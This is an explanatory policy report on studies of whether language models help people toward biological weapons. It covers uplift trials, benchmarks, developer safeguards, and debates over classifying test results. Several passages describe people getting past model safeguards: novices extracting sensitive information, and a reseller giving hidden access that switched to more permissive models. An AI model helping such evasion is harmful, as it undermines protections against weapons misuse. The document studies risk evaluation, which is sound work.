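Since 2023, researchers have published experiments on whether large language models (LLMs), the AI systems behind chatbots, could help someone make a biological weapon. Universities ran very few of these experiments. Nobody needs a security clearance to read the results, and scientists who doubted a finding have been able to examine how the experimenters reached it, in one case by reviewing the participants' conversations with the models. On this evidence, the LLMs of 2025 could greatly improve untrained people's answers to biological problems on a computer, but had much less effect on their work in the laboratory.

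### The first experiments, 2023 and 2024

In 2023 a group at MIT asked a class of non-scientists to question chatbots, which gave them information with both peaceful and harmful uses. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, point out that the exercise had no control group, so nobody could tell how much the class would have found with a search engine. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.)

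In 2024, the RAND Corporation, an American think tank, reported a trial in which it had randomly assigned 15 teams to plan a biological attack with either the internet alone or the internet and an LLM. The two sets of plans did not differ significantly in how workable they were judged to be (p = 0.64, meaning that chance alone would produce a gap at least that large nearly two times in three). But a trial with 15 teams could easily have missed a moderate effect, and RAND tested the models available in summer 2023.

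OpenAI also published a trial in 2024, involving 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. It compared participants who used a less restricted version of its GPT-4 model with participants who had only the internet. On a ten-point accuracy scale, experts who used the model scored 0.88 points higher on average and students 0.25 points higher, but neither difference was statistically significant.

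These three studies are now mainly of historical interest. Experiments with control groups have replaced the MIT exercise, and developers have since replaced the models that RAND and OpenAI tested several times. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) treats the company's own later trials, which resembled RAND's in design, as an update to RAND's result. In the OpenAI trial, the people who knew most biology seemed to gain most from the model. Whether that pattern holds is still an open question, as most of the later published trials have studied novices. The review article *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that experts in neighbouring fields may use AI to fill gaps in their knowledge.

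### What developers claimed and what outsiders could check

Developers judge their models partly by benchmarks, and the biology benchmark that critics took most seriously in 2025 was the Virology Capabilities Test, written by SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit. Its questions are about fixing problems in laboratory work, often with an image to interpret, and they draw on practical know-how that people rarely write down. SecureBio meant the answers to be impossible to find online. Virologists with internet access averaged 22.1 per cent on questions in their own specialities. OpenAI's o3 model did better than 94 per cent of the experts, according to METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do.

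Such scores are hard to translate into a risk of attack. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, an analysis for the research organisation Epoch AI, Ho and Berg (2025) argued that a low score is reassuring but a high one is ambiguous, because benchmarks almost never capture the complications of real work. Most of the public biology benchmarks they examined had also become too easy within about two years, and a test on which every leading model scores near the top can no longer show that any of them is safe.

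High scores nevertheless changed what developers did. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards, which it calls AI Safety Level 3, to stop it from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic said it could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people with basic scientific training who tried to develop such weapons. OpenAI took a similar position later that year, when it first treated models, including ChatGPT Agent, as having "High" capability in biology, its rating for systems that could make existing routes to severe harm easier. It called the decision precautionary and said it lacked definitive evidence.

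Outsiders have trouble disputing a company's claim that it cannot rule out a risk, because they need to know how hard the company looked. Anthropic's main evidence came from trials in which people had up to two days to plan how they would acquire a biological weapon. One group had only the internet, and the other also had Claude with its safeguards removed. Biodefence experts graded the plans. Those written with Claude Opus 4 scored much higher and contained far fewer mistakes that would have made them fail.

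Ho and Berg could not work out what those scores meant. Anthropic had not published the grading scheme or the range of possible scores. It had set its threshold for serious concern at five times the control group's performance, which it put at 25 per cent. The threshold would therefore be 125 per cent, which could make sense if scores can go above 100. Ho and Berg accepted that a detailed grading scheme might help an attacker, but doubted that this explained all the omissions, since developers also left out harmless facts such as the score range or who had done the testing. Companies have a reason to test too little, because a worrying result brings extra restrictions on their products.

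Ho and Berg concluded that outsiders could do little more than take the developers' word, even though Anthropic had disclosed more than its competitors. Of the eight companies they examined, four (xAI, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek) had apparently released nothing about tests for biological risk. Although they criticized the quality of the evidence, Ho and Berg thought Anthropic had largely been right to add the safeguards, because the public evidence made the danger plausible and could not rule it out.

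### A laboratory trial that lowered some estimates

Between June and August 2025, Active Site, a nonprofit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, studied whether LLMs help novices with physical laboratory work. Nobody had yet published a large study of this question. The study, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. It randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous answers.

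Participants attended up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They worked alone on five tasks that together modelled how a laboratory makes a virus from a known genetic sequence. The tasks used stand-in materials instead of a dangerous agent. Everyone received safety training and a four-hour introduction to LLMs, but no instruction in laboratory technique. Staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

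The main measure was whether a participant completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with LLMs did so (5.2 per cent), as did five of the 76 without them (6.6 per cent). With so few successes, the data were compatible with LLMs cutting the success rate to a quarter or raising it more than two and a half times. After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues decided to pool all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that LLMs made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. A large benefit was therefore unlikely, but a modest one was more likely than not.

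Some of the detailed results favoured the LLM group. In growing cells, one of the core tasks, 68.8 per cent succeeded with LLMs and 55.3 per cent without, a difference just short of statistical significance. Among people who attended nearly every session, the gap was larger and statistically significant. For 21 of the 22 stages that the researchers tracked, a larger share of the LLM group reached the stage. But the models often recommended the wrong materials for another core task, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single LLM. During the trial, the LLM users lost confidence that the models were helping them, while people without LLMs became more convinced that the models would have helped.

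Many people had expected LLMs to help more than they did in the trial. Its designers had assumed that 40.4 per cent of the LLM group and 18.8 per cent of the others would complete the core tasks. Subject-matter experts and "superforecasters", people with strong records of predicting events, made their own forecasts for the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. According to Hong and colleagues, these forecasters expected 27 per cent to succeed with LLMs and 12 per cent without. METR, one of whose researchers helped to run the trial, reports that several people somewhat lowered their estimates of the risk afterwards. The institute found that its forecasters' estimates of biological risk moved closer together after they saw the results and one another's forecasts.

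The trial was much more useful for correcting those forecasts than for measuring small effects. So few people in either group finished the core tasks that the researchers calculated only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The trial therefore did not refute Anthropic's statement that the company could not rule out a risk, but it showed that an LLM's high score on a virology test did not mean a novice using it could do the work.

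Readers can judge these limits because the researchers disclosed them. They registered the design before the participants started and later explained how they had deviated from it. After the study ended, but before they knew who had been in which group, they lowered the pass mark for the last of the core tasks. In a classified study, only cleared reviewers could ask whether such a change had affected the result. The trial was still not fully independent, since one of its funders was the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers. The Forum and another funder, Sentinel Bio, each had a representative on the advisory board that authorised publication, although neither had authority over the design.

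### Stronger evidence from computer tasks

Later in February 2026, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reported a contrasting result. The study gave novices eight sets of biology problems that they could solve at a computer ("in silico"). Ten participants with backgrounds in subjects such as English or philosophy alternated between working with and without LLMs. Another 47, who had scientific or technical training and could program, each typically worked on one long problem, either with LLMs or without them. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest problems.

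Novices with LLMs were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95 per cent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They beat experts on three of the four problem sets that had expert scores. Nearly 90 per cent said they had little difficulty getting sensitive information from the models despite the safeguards. The models working alone often scored higher than the novices using them, which suggests that the novices were not using them as effectively as they could have.

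This strengthened the developers' claim that LLMs help untrained people with the knowledge that dangerous work requires. Anthropic's evidence had relied on a private grading scheme and its own models. Zhang and colleagues used models from several companies and openly described their tests and the comparison. Some details they disclosed call for caution. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question, so differences in time may explain part of the novices' advantage over them. Some participants found questions from two public benchmarks posted online, and the researchers could not rule out that people in the control group had used LLMs elsewhere.

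In a third study, from Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights, Gupta and colleagues asked 527 people with limited scientific training to write attack plans for a fictional scenario. Of these, 139 worked on biological attacks. Some had only the internet, some also had an unreleased Amazon model, and some planned without the model and then revised their work with it. Experts graded the plans without knowing which involved the model. The researchers decided in advance that the model gave "material" help only if the improvement in a score was statistically significant and at least a tenth of the scale, both for people starting from scratch and for people revising. The model met that standard for radiological weapons but not for biological ones. Amazon then retrained the model, added filters and reported that it no longer exceeded the thresholds.

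Anthropic had found a large improvement in biological planning, but Amazon found no material improvement. The two companies tested different models in different scenarios and set different standards for a meaningful gain. Amazon's test was demanding, because a model that helped people write a first plan but not improve an existing one would have failed it. Other scientists can debate that choice because Amazon published its criteria, although it did not name the model. They cannot apply the same criteria to Anthropic's trials because the plans and grading scheme remain private.

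### What the 2026 models may have changed

Hong and colleagues tested LLMs from mid-2025 and warned against using their result to estimate the worst that the most advanced models could do. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (November 2026), Rodriguez, Mak and Admans analysed the transcripts from that study for SecureBio and RAND. They found that the models had frequently given wrong advice, so the novices' lack of practical skill was not the only thing that held them back. They also found that 2026 models gave more accurate advice.

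This weakens the most reassuring interpretation of the trial, which is that novices failed only because nobody can learn laboratory technique from text, so better models would make little difference. If they failed partly because the models were wrong, better models might help. But an accurate recommendation does not guarantee a successful experiment, and the reanalysis did not put new novices in a laboratory with the newer models. It estimates how one obstacle has changed, but not how many people would now finish the tasks.

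The disagreement is largely about "tacit knowledge", the practical know-how that the Corson panel thought people seldom pass on in print. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (2026), Jia, Chandler Bostock, Mak and several SecureBio colleagues argued that biosecurity professionals rely too much on this barrier, because the simplest harmful uses of biology need only basic laboratory skills. They based this on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience, not a new experiment.

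The trials support part of their argument. More than half of the Active Site participants without LLMs managed to grow cells, which the researchers had expected most novices to fail at. In a small pilot that Anthropic ran in 2024, all eight participants did surprisingly well at basic laboratory work, with or without Claude. The US government's Los Alamos National Laboratory later gave a task to ten employees with no laboratory experience. Those with an OpenAI model did slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant. But very few of Active Site's participants completed the whole core sequence. Basic skills may be easier to learn than experts assumed, while a long series of steps remains difficult because a novice has to succeed at all of them.

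### Who runs the studies

A university's ban on classified research applies only to that university, so the table groups the human experiments described above by the kind of organisation that ran them.

| Study | Host | Participants | Result for biology |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIT classroom exercise, 2023 | University | A class of non-scientists | Chatbots supplied sensitive information; no control group |
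| RAND trial, 2024 | Think tank | 15 teams | No significant difference |
| OpenAI trial, 2024 | Developer | 100 experts and students | Small gains, not significant |
| Anthropic laboratory pilot, 2024 | Developer | 8 novices | No sign of uplift |
| Los Alamos pilot, 2025 | Government laboratory | 10 novices | Slight gain, not significant |
| Anthropic planning trials, 2025 | Developer | Not stated in its 2025 account | Much better plans with Claude |
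| Hong and colleagues, 2026 | Nonprofit | 153 novices | No significant difference on the core tasks |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2026 | Company and nonprofit, with university co-authors | 57 novices | 4.16 times as accurate |
| Gupta and colleagues, 2026 | Developer | 527 in all, 139 in biology | No material uplift |

One of the nine studies, the earliest and simplest, took place at a university. AI developers ran four. Zhang's study came from SecureBio and Scale AI, which supplies data and tests to AI developers. Four of its 19 authors were at Oxford or Berkeley. If a government had classified that work, those four might have had to leave the project or do their part elsewhere, but campus rules would not have affected most of the team.

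This count is incomplete, because developers describe more trials in the documents that accompany their new models, and some academics have published other small experiments. But the main public benchmarks follow a similar pattern. SecureBio wrote the virology test, and FutureHouse, another nonprofit, wrote LAB-Bench, a widely used set of questions about laboratory research.

Universities matter more to the field than the table shows. Active Site advertised for participants at local universities, and four in five of its participants were undergraduates. Amazon found novices through professors and student mailing lists, and most of its technical graders in biology had finished or nearly finished doctorates or had worked on biological weapons. A nonprofit or company can run a study without a campus laboratory, but it draws heavily on university students and graduates.

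Those people may also go to work for the developers. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that Zhang joined OpenAI in June 2026, four months after his paper appeared. It also describes a new AI Biosecurity Lab in the United Kingdom. The government has promised the lab £100 million, and OpenAI and Anthropic have together promised up to £200 million. That money could pay for many more trials, but up to two-thirds of it would come from the companies whose models need checking.

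Because little of this work happens on campuses, university bans would be the immediate obstacle for only a few academic groups if all of it were classified. Nonprofits such as Active Site would instead need a facility clearance and cleared staff to continue. The current US classification order would probably not cover a trial funded only with private money. A government could most easily classify studies it paid for or ran itself, such as the Los Alamos pilot.

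### Limits that openness already has

Researchers in this field already withhold a good deal of information, and they have legal reasons to do so. Someone who studies how AI could help with weapons development, or publishes the results, may unintentionally violate national security laws or treaties such as the Biological Weapons Convention and the Chemical Weapons Convention. The legal risk is greatest in realistic uplift studies, because participants have to attempt the weapons-related work themselves. Much of the relevant evidence is also classified, especially evidence about how states use AI. The open studies therefore provide a great deal of evidence about students using chatbots but almost none about government weapons programmes.

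Researchers usually avoid the legal problem by giving participants a harmless task that resembles a dangerous one. This lets them publish their methods, but readers cannot be sure how well the substitute predicts performance on the dangerous task. Active Site's study might overstate the danger because it supplied an equipped laboratory and materials, which an attacker would have to obtain without attracting attention. It might also understate the danger, since a determined person could keep trying for longer than eight weeks. Gupta and colleagues did no laboratory work and instead asked experts to estimate whether written plans would succeed, so errors in the experts' estimates also affect the result.

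Benchmark developers keep many questions private, partly because participants can find published ones online, as a few did in Zhang's study. Outsiders therefore cannot check whether the private questions are fair or their official answers are correct. SecureBio partly addressed this problem by publishing a description of its test and the scores of human experts, which let Ho and Berg compare the test with other benchmarks.

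Outside researchers also depend on developers for access. *ABC-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents (systems that carry out a series of actions on their own), compared models with biologists who had up to five hours for each task. It marked some scores as unreliable because the models had refused at least half of the questions, and a few models had refused all of them. A refusal shows that a safeguard is working but gives little evidence of what the model could do if someone got past it. Testing that requires a version with the safeguards removed, which a company may provide to people it trusts, including some governments with testing agreements.

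Time is a further limit on such trials. METR observes that companies usually have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. Setting up the Active Site trial took four people more than a year, and four new leading models appeared while it ran. The trial cost $1.9 million, which is within the range of what the main benchmarks cost, but METR thinks skilled staff are harder to find than money. METR suggests running such trials about twice a year and using them to check the quicker tests that companies run on each model.

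Secrecy would make these delays longer. Active Site published its results about eight months after the first session. When MIT's committee looked into security clearances in 2002, a single one could take more than twice that long.

The researchers' own judgement is the last check on what the public sees. Active Site asked its board of biosecurity, virology and national security experts to consider the ethical risks of publication, and the board approved the paper with its success rates, assessment protocols and statistical methods included. This review controlled publication without classification and was quick enough for the findings to be useful. But readers cannot tell how the board would have handled a more alarming result, or whether the two members who represented funders would have had a say in withholding it.

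## Restricted testing by governments, national laboratories and AI developers, 2023 to 2026

Active Site could publish its success rates because it ran the trial itself and its board agreed. Government institutes, national laboratories and AI developers also test the same models, but their results reach the public only in summary or not at all. These organisations already have the staff, buildings and access to models that secret work would need, so AI-bio research would most likely move to them if a government made it secret.

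### The call for classified testing, October 2024

The *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Biden, 2024), usually called NSM-25, divided the testing of AI models among federal agencies. The AI Safety Institute, an office of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), would lead voluntary unclassified tests of new models before their release, including tests for biological and chemical weapons risks. Other agencies would add classified tests in their own fields, with the National Security Agency covering cyber attacks and the Energy Department covering nuclear and radiological weapons.

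President Biden ordered the government to "advance classified evaluations" of advanced AI models' ability to create or worsen deliberate chemical and biological threats. The Energy Department, the Department of Homeland Security and the AI Safety Institute had 210 days to write a roadmap for these tests. Within 270 days of the order, the Energy Department had to start a pilot project with the experts and facilities to run them. Homeland Security would supply information about threats, judge which tests were feasible and help interpret the results.

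The roadmap also had to include safeguards so that nobody would mistake the tests for the development of offensive weapons, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's (2024) summary of the memorandum. Matthew Meselson had warned of the same suspicion in 1970. The memorandum did not explain how a government could reassure others about tests it would not let them see.

Testing AI models for nuclear risk was to move much faster than testing them for biological risk. The Energy Department had 120 days to develop a way of testing for nuclear risk and 30 days after receiving a model to finish its first evaluations. The requirements for biology were a plan and a pilot. A likely reason is that the department already held most of the relevant nuclear secrets and employed people cleared to use them, while most knowledge of dangerous biology is in open journals and has no single owner.

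Biden did not specify a role for universities in the classified biological tests. He asked the National Science Foundation to bring research institutions and scientific publishers together to write voluntary standards for publishing biological models and data that others could misuse. Test results would go to the developers, to other agencies and to the president's national security adviser, with a yearly summary for the president. The memorandum's section on testing did not require a public version.

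### What was still in force in December 2026

Both biological deadlines fell after President Trump took office, the roadmap's in May 2025 and the pilot's in July. Neither the roadmap nor any result from the pilot seems to be public, so outsiders cannot tell whether the agencies finished either one. The Los Alamos trial with ten novices shows that at least one Energy Department laboratory was doing related work in 2025 and could publish some of it.

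In June 2026 Trump issued *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026), which "rescinds and replaces" NSM-25 and its associated guidance. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* also treats it as a replacement. Most of the new memorandum's instructions are about getting advanced AI to soldiers and intelligence officers quickly. The public text contains no instruction to test models for chemical or biological weapons risks.

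Some of its provisions could still support such tests. Agencies must form partnerships with willing companies, which may include joint red-team exercises and help with vetting staff. They must also plan an AI test range and write standard testing methods "at appropriate classification levels", although these methods are mainly for systems the government uses. Trump ordered a classified annex within 90 days, by early September. It may renew Biden's instruction on biology, but only people with security clearances could know whether it does.

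*U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026), an Arms Control Association article, describes the memorandum and an executive order issued a few days earlier as signs that the administration had become more cautious after placing few restrictions on AI companies. The order asks developers to share certain new models with the government before release, but sharing remains voluntary. By December 2026, the only public presidential call for classified biological tests of AI models had lapsed, though agencies could still run such tests and classify the results under their ordinary powers.

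### The American centre and its British counterpart

Unclassified government testing is better established. The AI Safety Institute announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024, two months before Biden's memorandum. Covington's *White House Issues National Security Memorandum on Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes the agreements as covering research, testing and evaluation. The Trump administration turned the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan* says the administration's July 2025 plan puts CAISI in charge of evaluating leading models for national security risks, together with agencies that know more about biology.

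CAISI's own staff do not need classified information for tests of this kind, but the tests are still restricted. They use models that are not yet on sale, and the developer and the government decide together what to release. Some results are public. In late 2024 the American institute and its British counterpart published a joint report on a version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet that included tests of its biological abilities.

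Developers can also decline to take part. The think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) found that voluntary information-sharing between laboratories and the government already faced hurdles, and expected it to become less adequate as companies had more to lose from openness. It also thought the companies lacked national security expertise. *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*, by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, another Washington think tank, urges lawmakers to fund CAISI's work on biology.

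Britain set up its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in 2025. It is part of the government's science department and depends on developers to share models voluntarily. In May 2024 it reported that several models had answered more than 600 private chemistry and biology questions about as well as people with doctoral training. The finding indicated that the risk deserved attention, but the institute withheld the questions and the models' names, so readers could not check the answers or find out which company to ask about them.

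University scientists have had a larger role in the British institute than in any planned American classified programme. Its research directors have included Oxford professors. Staff must pass government security checks, and some posts require higher clearance, so some of the institute's work might still be closed to foreign academics. Visiting professors who help run a test also need others to check their work.

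### The Energy Department's laboratories and the Genesis Mission

The Energy Department runs the American laboratories that design nuclear weapons, along with several large centres for open science. When Biden issued his memorandum, Jill Hruby, then head of the department's National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), called the department "unique among federal agencies" in combining science with national security. The NNSA would lead tests for nuclear risk and help coordinate the government's assessments of chemical and biological threats, according to the department's *DOE and NNSA Advance Historic Effort to Harness AI National Security Mission*. Classified work in these laboratories requires a clearance.

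Some universities already help to manage national laboratories. The University of California and the Texas A&M University System, along with the research organisation Battelle, are members of the company that operates Los Alamos. Membership gives the universities a say in running the laboratory, but it does not entitle ordinary professors on their campuses to see its secret results.

University researchers have also advised the Department of Energy from outside. In 2024 the department asked for comments on FASST, a plan that would have used its classified and unclassified data to build scientific AI models. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2024) replied with advice on the department's tests of chemical, biological and nuclear risk, and on how to weigh national security against releasing models openly. The advice is public, but it does not show what the department's testers did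 next.

Trump launched a larger effort, the Genesis Mission, in November 2025 and put the Energy Department in charge. This research programme aims to train AI systems on very large scientific datasets to speed up discoveries. It was not set up to test commercial models for danger, but the June 2026 memorandum requires the department to also use it to develop AI for national security missions, including through partnerships with companies.

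The mission could make the department a much more capable tester, because testers need the same computers, data and specialists as builders. But independent scrutiny would be weaker if one department built biological AI systems, tested them for danger and decided which results to classify. A university group might use federal data or money to find a problem in one of these systems, and the department that built it could then classify the finding.

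### Michigan's computing centre for Los Alamos

The largest recent partnership between an open university and a weapons laboratory is in Michigan. On 19 November 2026 the University of Michigan's regents voted 7 to 1 for a computing centre in Ypsilanti Township, near Ann Arbor. Los Alamos would use about 90 per cent of the centre's capacity and the university's researchers about 10 per cent, according to Michigan Public's *U-M Regents approve "research computing center" in Ypsilanti Township* (2026). The university holds Michigan Public's licence. WEMU's *U-M Board of Regents votes to proceed with Ypsi Township research computing* (2026) puts the first phase at $450 million and the opening in autumn 2031. The whole project would cost about $1.25 billion.

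The university has said that its work with Los Alamos will consist only of computer modelling to keep the existing nuclear stockpile safe and reliable without live tests. It plans to use its own share for projects such as drug discovery and the analysis of brain tumours, according to Michigan Public's *University of Michigan chooses site for controversial "computing center" near Ypsilanti* (2026). An earlier plan was for two centres, one for classified activities and one for unclassified AI research, according to a report by the news site MLive that was relayed in June 2025 by Kiss FM Detroit's *University of Michigan to Approve Land Purchase for $1.2B Data Centers* (2025). The university also had a five-year, $15 million research contract with Los Alamos that covered AI and computer modelling.

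Neither partner appears to have announced any testing for biological risk at the site, but the arrangement shows how a university can support restricted work without asking its professors to do it on campus. The university buys the land and oversees the building, the laboratory uses most of the computers, and the two groups need not share data or results. Michigan gave up its Willow Run Laboratories in 1972 after protests about secret military research. It considered a site at Willow Run for the new centre before choosing the one on Textile Road.

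The university's president, Domenico Grasso, argued that its computers no longer meet the demands of modern research and that without the centre it could lose its place among the leading research institutions. Paul Brown, the regent who voted against the centre, objected to the location and wanted a community that would agree to host it. CBS News' *University of Michigan Board of Regents approves controversial research computing* lists wider objections, including pollution, nuclear weapons research and a lack of openness by the university. Because Michigan's public universities do not need local approval for their buildings, the township plans to go to court. It also hopes that the governor-elect, Jocelyn Benson, will bring in the one-year pause on new data centres that she has supported.

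In the 1960s, secret contracts at Michigan paid for faculty and student jobs, and a campus newspaper could ask professors about the contracts. At the new centre, most of the people with information to disclose would work for Los Alamos. If the centre ever used part of its capacity for classified tests of AI and biology, Michigan's biologists would be no better able to check the results than biologists elsewhere.

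### Developers, their contractors and RAND

AI developers probably do more of this testing than any government. They hold the models, including versions without safeguards, and can start testing before anyone outside knows that a model exists. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind test their models' biological abilities themselves and often hire specialists such as SecureBio and Red Queen Bio, according to *One screw-up ... and we will destroy any remaining trust*, a Financial Times article carried by The Irish Times. These contractors need no security clearance for the companies' private tests, but their contracts can limit what they publish.

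Steph Guerra, who leads work on AI and biology at RAND, told the newspaper that nobody can test biology "end to end" because nobody can let a person build a weapon. Jasper Götting of SecureBio added that measuring a jump in biological ability usually takes slow and costly laboratory experiments, whereas a jump in cyber ability is easy to detect. A national laboratory with cleared staff could use better information about attackers and handle more dangerous materials than Active Site could, but it would still have to estimate the last steps of building a weapon.

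RAND publishes studies that anyone can read, and it also runs research centres for the Defense Department, where some staff hold clearances and do classified work. It could take on a study that a university had to refuse, and a RAND group doing open AI-bio research could in principle continue that research in secret under the same director.

People who move between government and these institutes bring their experience with them. In a podcast, RAND (2026) introduced Guerra as the main author of a new report on biological defences in the age of AI. She had worked on biosecurity at the White House science office and then at NIST, where she built up the government's ability to test AI models for national security weaknesses. Her case suggests that RAND's public work benefits from what officials learn in government. But if she saw classified results there, she would have to leave them out of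 her public work, and readers would not know whether those results had changed her mind.

Universities also recruit former officials. Elizabeth Sherwood-Randall, formerly President Biden's homeland security adviser, led a Harvard project on biology and AI that reported in August 2026. Its advisers included Hruby, the former energy secretary Ernest Moniz and Jason Matheny, who has led RAND. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) lists 15 contributing authors, nine of them graduate students. If the project had depended on classified test results, students without clearances could not have worked on it.

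The table compares the main places where restricted testing already happens.

| Who runs the tests | Clearance | Part played by universities | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, for the US government | Not needed for its unclassified tests | Advice from outside | Some reports; the rest goes to developers and agencies |
| Energy Department laboratories | Needed for classified work | Some help to manage laboratories | Selected studies, such as the Los Alamos pilot |
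| UK AI Security Institute | Security checks, higher for some posts | Academics have held senior posts | Overall findings, often without questions or model names |
| AI developers | Not needed for private tests | A few academics as partners or graders | Summaries chosen by the company |
| Contractors such as SecureBio | Not needed for private tests | Some academic co-authors | Their own studies; contract work only if the client agrees |
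| RAND | Needed for its classified projects | Not needed to run its studies | Open reports; nothing from classified projects |

### Anthropic's five biology cases

Companies also learn about risk by watching how people use their products, and outsiders are even less able to check that evidence than the results of a laboratory trial. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, published on 10 September 2026, describes five cases in which scientists had used Claude for work that could support the development of biological weapons.

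In the first case, Anthropic's safeguards blocked a request for help with a grant application. A military institute was to carry out the proposed research, which would have made a mosquito-borne virus more dangerous. Investigators traced the request to a service that gave dozens of life scientists hidden access to Claude from countries where Anthropic does not operate. Anthropic closed the accounts, but the operator returned within days. The service then began using other companies' more permissive models for biology questions that Claude would refuse.

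The second researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks about how bird flu adapts to mammals. The safeguards kept this person on Anthropic's weakest models, and the company judged that those models gave limited, mainly clerical help. In the third case, a customer of another reseller used a much stronger model, Opus 5, to draft a whole grant application on viruses related to smallpox in about an hour. The last two researchers used Claude to study or redesign toxins in state-supported programmes. Anthropic's filters blocked little of their work because the company had designed them to stop novices from making known weapons, and these researchers were experts working on new compounds with possible medical uses.

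Anthropic withheld the names of the scientists, their institutions and their countries, and most biological details, but named the virus in the first case. It said it was not accusing anyone of intending harm and that naming these working scientists could expose them to harm. A search of 30 days of activity linked to hostile states' institutions had found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Anthropic did not say how many of the rest caused concern.

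The New York Times article *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* (Volz) gives the reactions of two outside experts who read the report before publication. Andrew Weber, a former Pentagon official for nuclear, chemical and biological defence, called the cases "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" at work. Susan Monarez, a former director of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, thought the report supported fears about covert use of AI. Weber's description goes further than Anthropic's, since the company had said it could not tell whether the research was meant for weapons.

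Gregory Koblentz, who studies biological weapons at George Mason University, was more doubtful. He told Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, that nobody could tell from the cases what connection, if any, the research had to a weapons programme. All the pathogens were current threats to public health, and armies also study diseases to protect their own troops. He would want to see each researcher's publications, the institution's affiliations and funding, and other evidence that the country had a weapons programme. Anthropic left out these facts. An anonymous specialist told Gounder that the cases could also describe legitimate scientists who had evaded a regional block to get the tools their American colleagues use.

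Koblentz's objection is hard to answer from the published material. The evidence that people evaded Anthropic's controls looks strong, because the company could see the accounts and the routing. The evidence of a weapons connection is much weaker, and readers have to trust the company's selection of five cases. Anthropic also has an interest in its conclusion that developers should offer advanced biological abilities only to vetted users and keep enough data to detect misuse. That conclusion may well be right, but it would also favour companies that can afford such a system.

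This evidence is private but not classified, and the government could not easily classify it while only the company held it. Anthropic shared findings with the authorities and said that developers would increasingly see threats that governments cannot. This is a reversal, since officials usually hold the secrets and outsiders ask for access. A university scientist would need the company's permission to check the five cases. A security clearance would not help unless the government had received the underlying records.

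### Who wants to classify these findings

No one appears to have publicly proposed classifying all AI-bio findings. Biden came closest in his memorandum, but he asked only for some government tests to be secret. Most proposals since then have been for narrower controls or more testing.

In early 2026, more than 100 researchers endorsed a plan to restrict a small part of the data on dangerous viruses and leave most biological data open. Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* quotes Jassi Pannu of Johns Hopkins, who co-wrote the plan and wants legitimate researchers to have access through a system that records who downloads the data. A proposal published by Harvard's Belfer Center would license private auditors to enforce safeguards to government standards. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* calls for investment in model evaluation.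 Tom Inglesby, who directs the Johns Hopkins centre, says that no American policy requires developers to test for biological risk. In *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026), he says the public needs to know that the government is reviewing the most powerful models.

One argument for going further and classifying results is that publication is permanent. Pannu and her colleagues make this point about data, and it also applies to findings. An agency can later release a harmless result it has classified, but it cannot undo the release of a dangerous one. Pannu also notes that experts have repeatedly failed to predict what AI will be able to do, so a result that looks harmless today may become dangerous when combined with a newer model.

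Secrecy would also permit more realistic tests. Researchers who work in the open use harmless stand-in tasks and have to guess what an attacker could obtain. Cleared testers could base a trial on intelligence about what particular groups have tried, which is why Biden wanted Homeland Security to help design and interpret the tests. Government testers would also face less legal risk than a university team that had study participants plan an attack. Publishing a ranking of models by how much they help with dangerous biology could help attackers choose one. This is a practical concern because the operators of the service in Anthropic's first case were choosing models by how rarely they refused.

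The same case also weakens the argument, because those operators found the permissive models by sending them requests and did not need a published study. Secrecy would probably have kept more information from regulators and customers than from the operators. The argument for secrecy is much stronger for transcripts, designs and trials based on intelligence than for simple comparisons of novices with and without a chatbot. Those comparisons have done the most to correct experts' forecasts, and classifying them would leave people without security clearance relying on uncorrected forecasts.

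Secrecy could also increase without anyone proposing it if funding for biologists moved to the Pentagon. Gounder reports that a new agreement on biodefence and pandemic preparedness could shift as much as $2 billion of NIH's money there. The health department has rarely used its power to classify, and Pentagon officials use theirs far more often.

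## What today's university rules would do to a classified AI-biosecurity project

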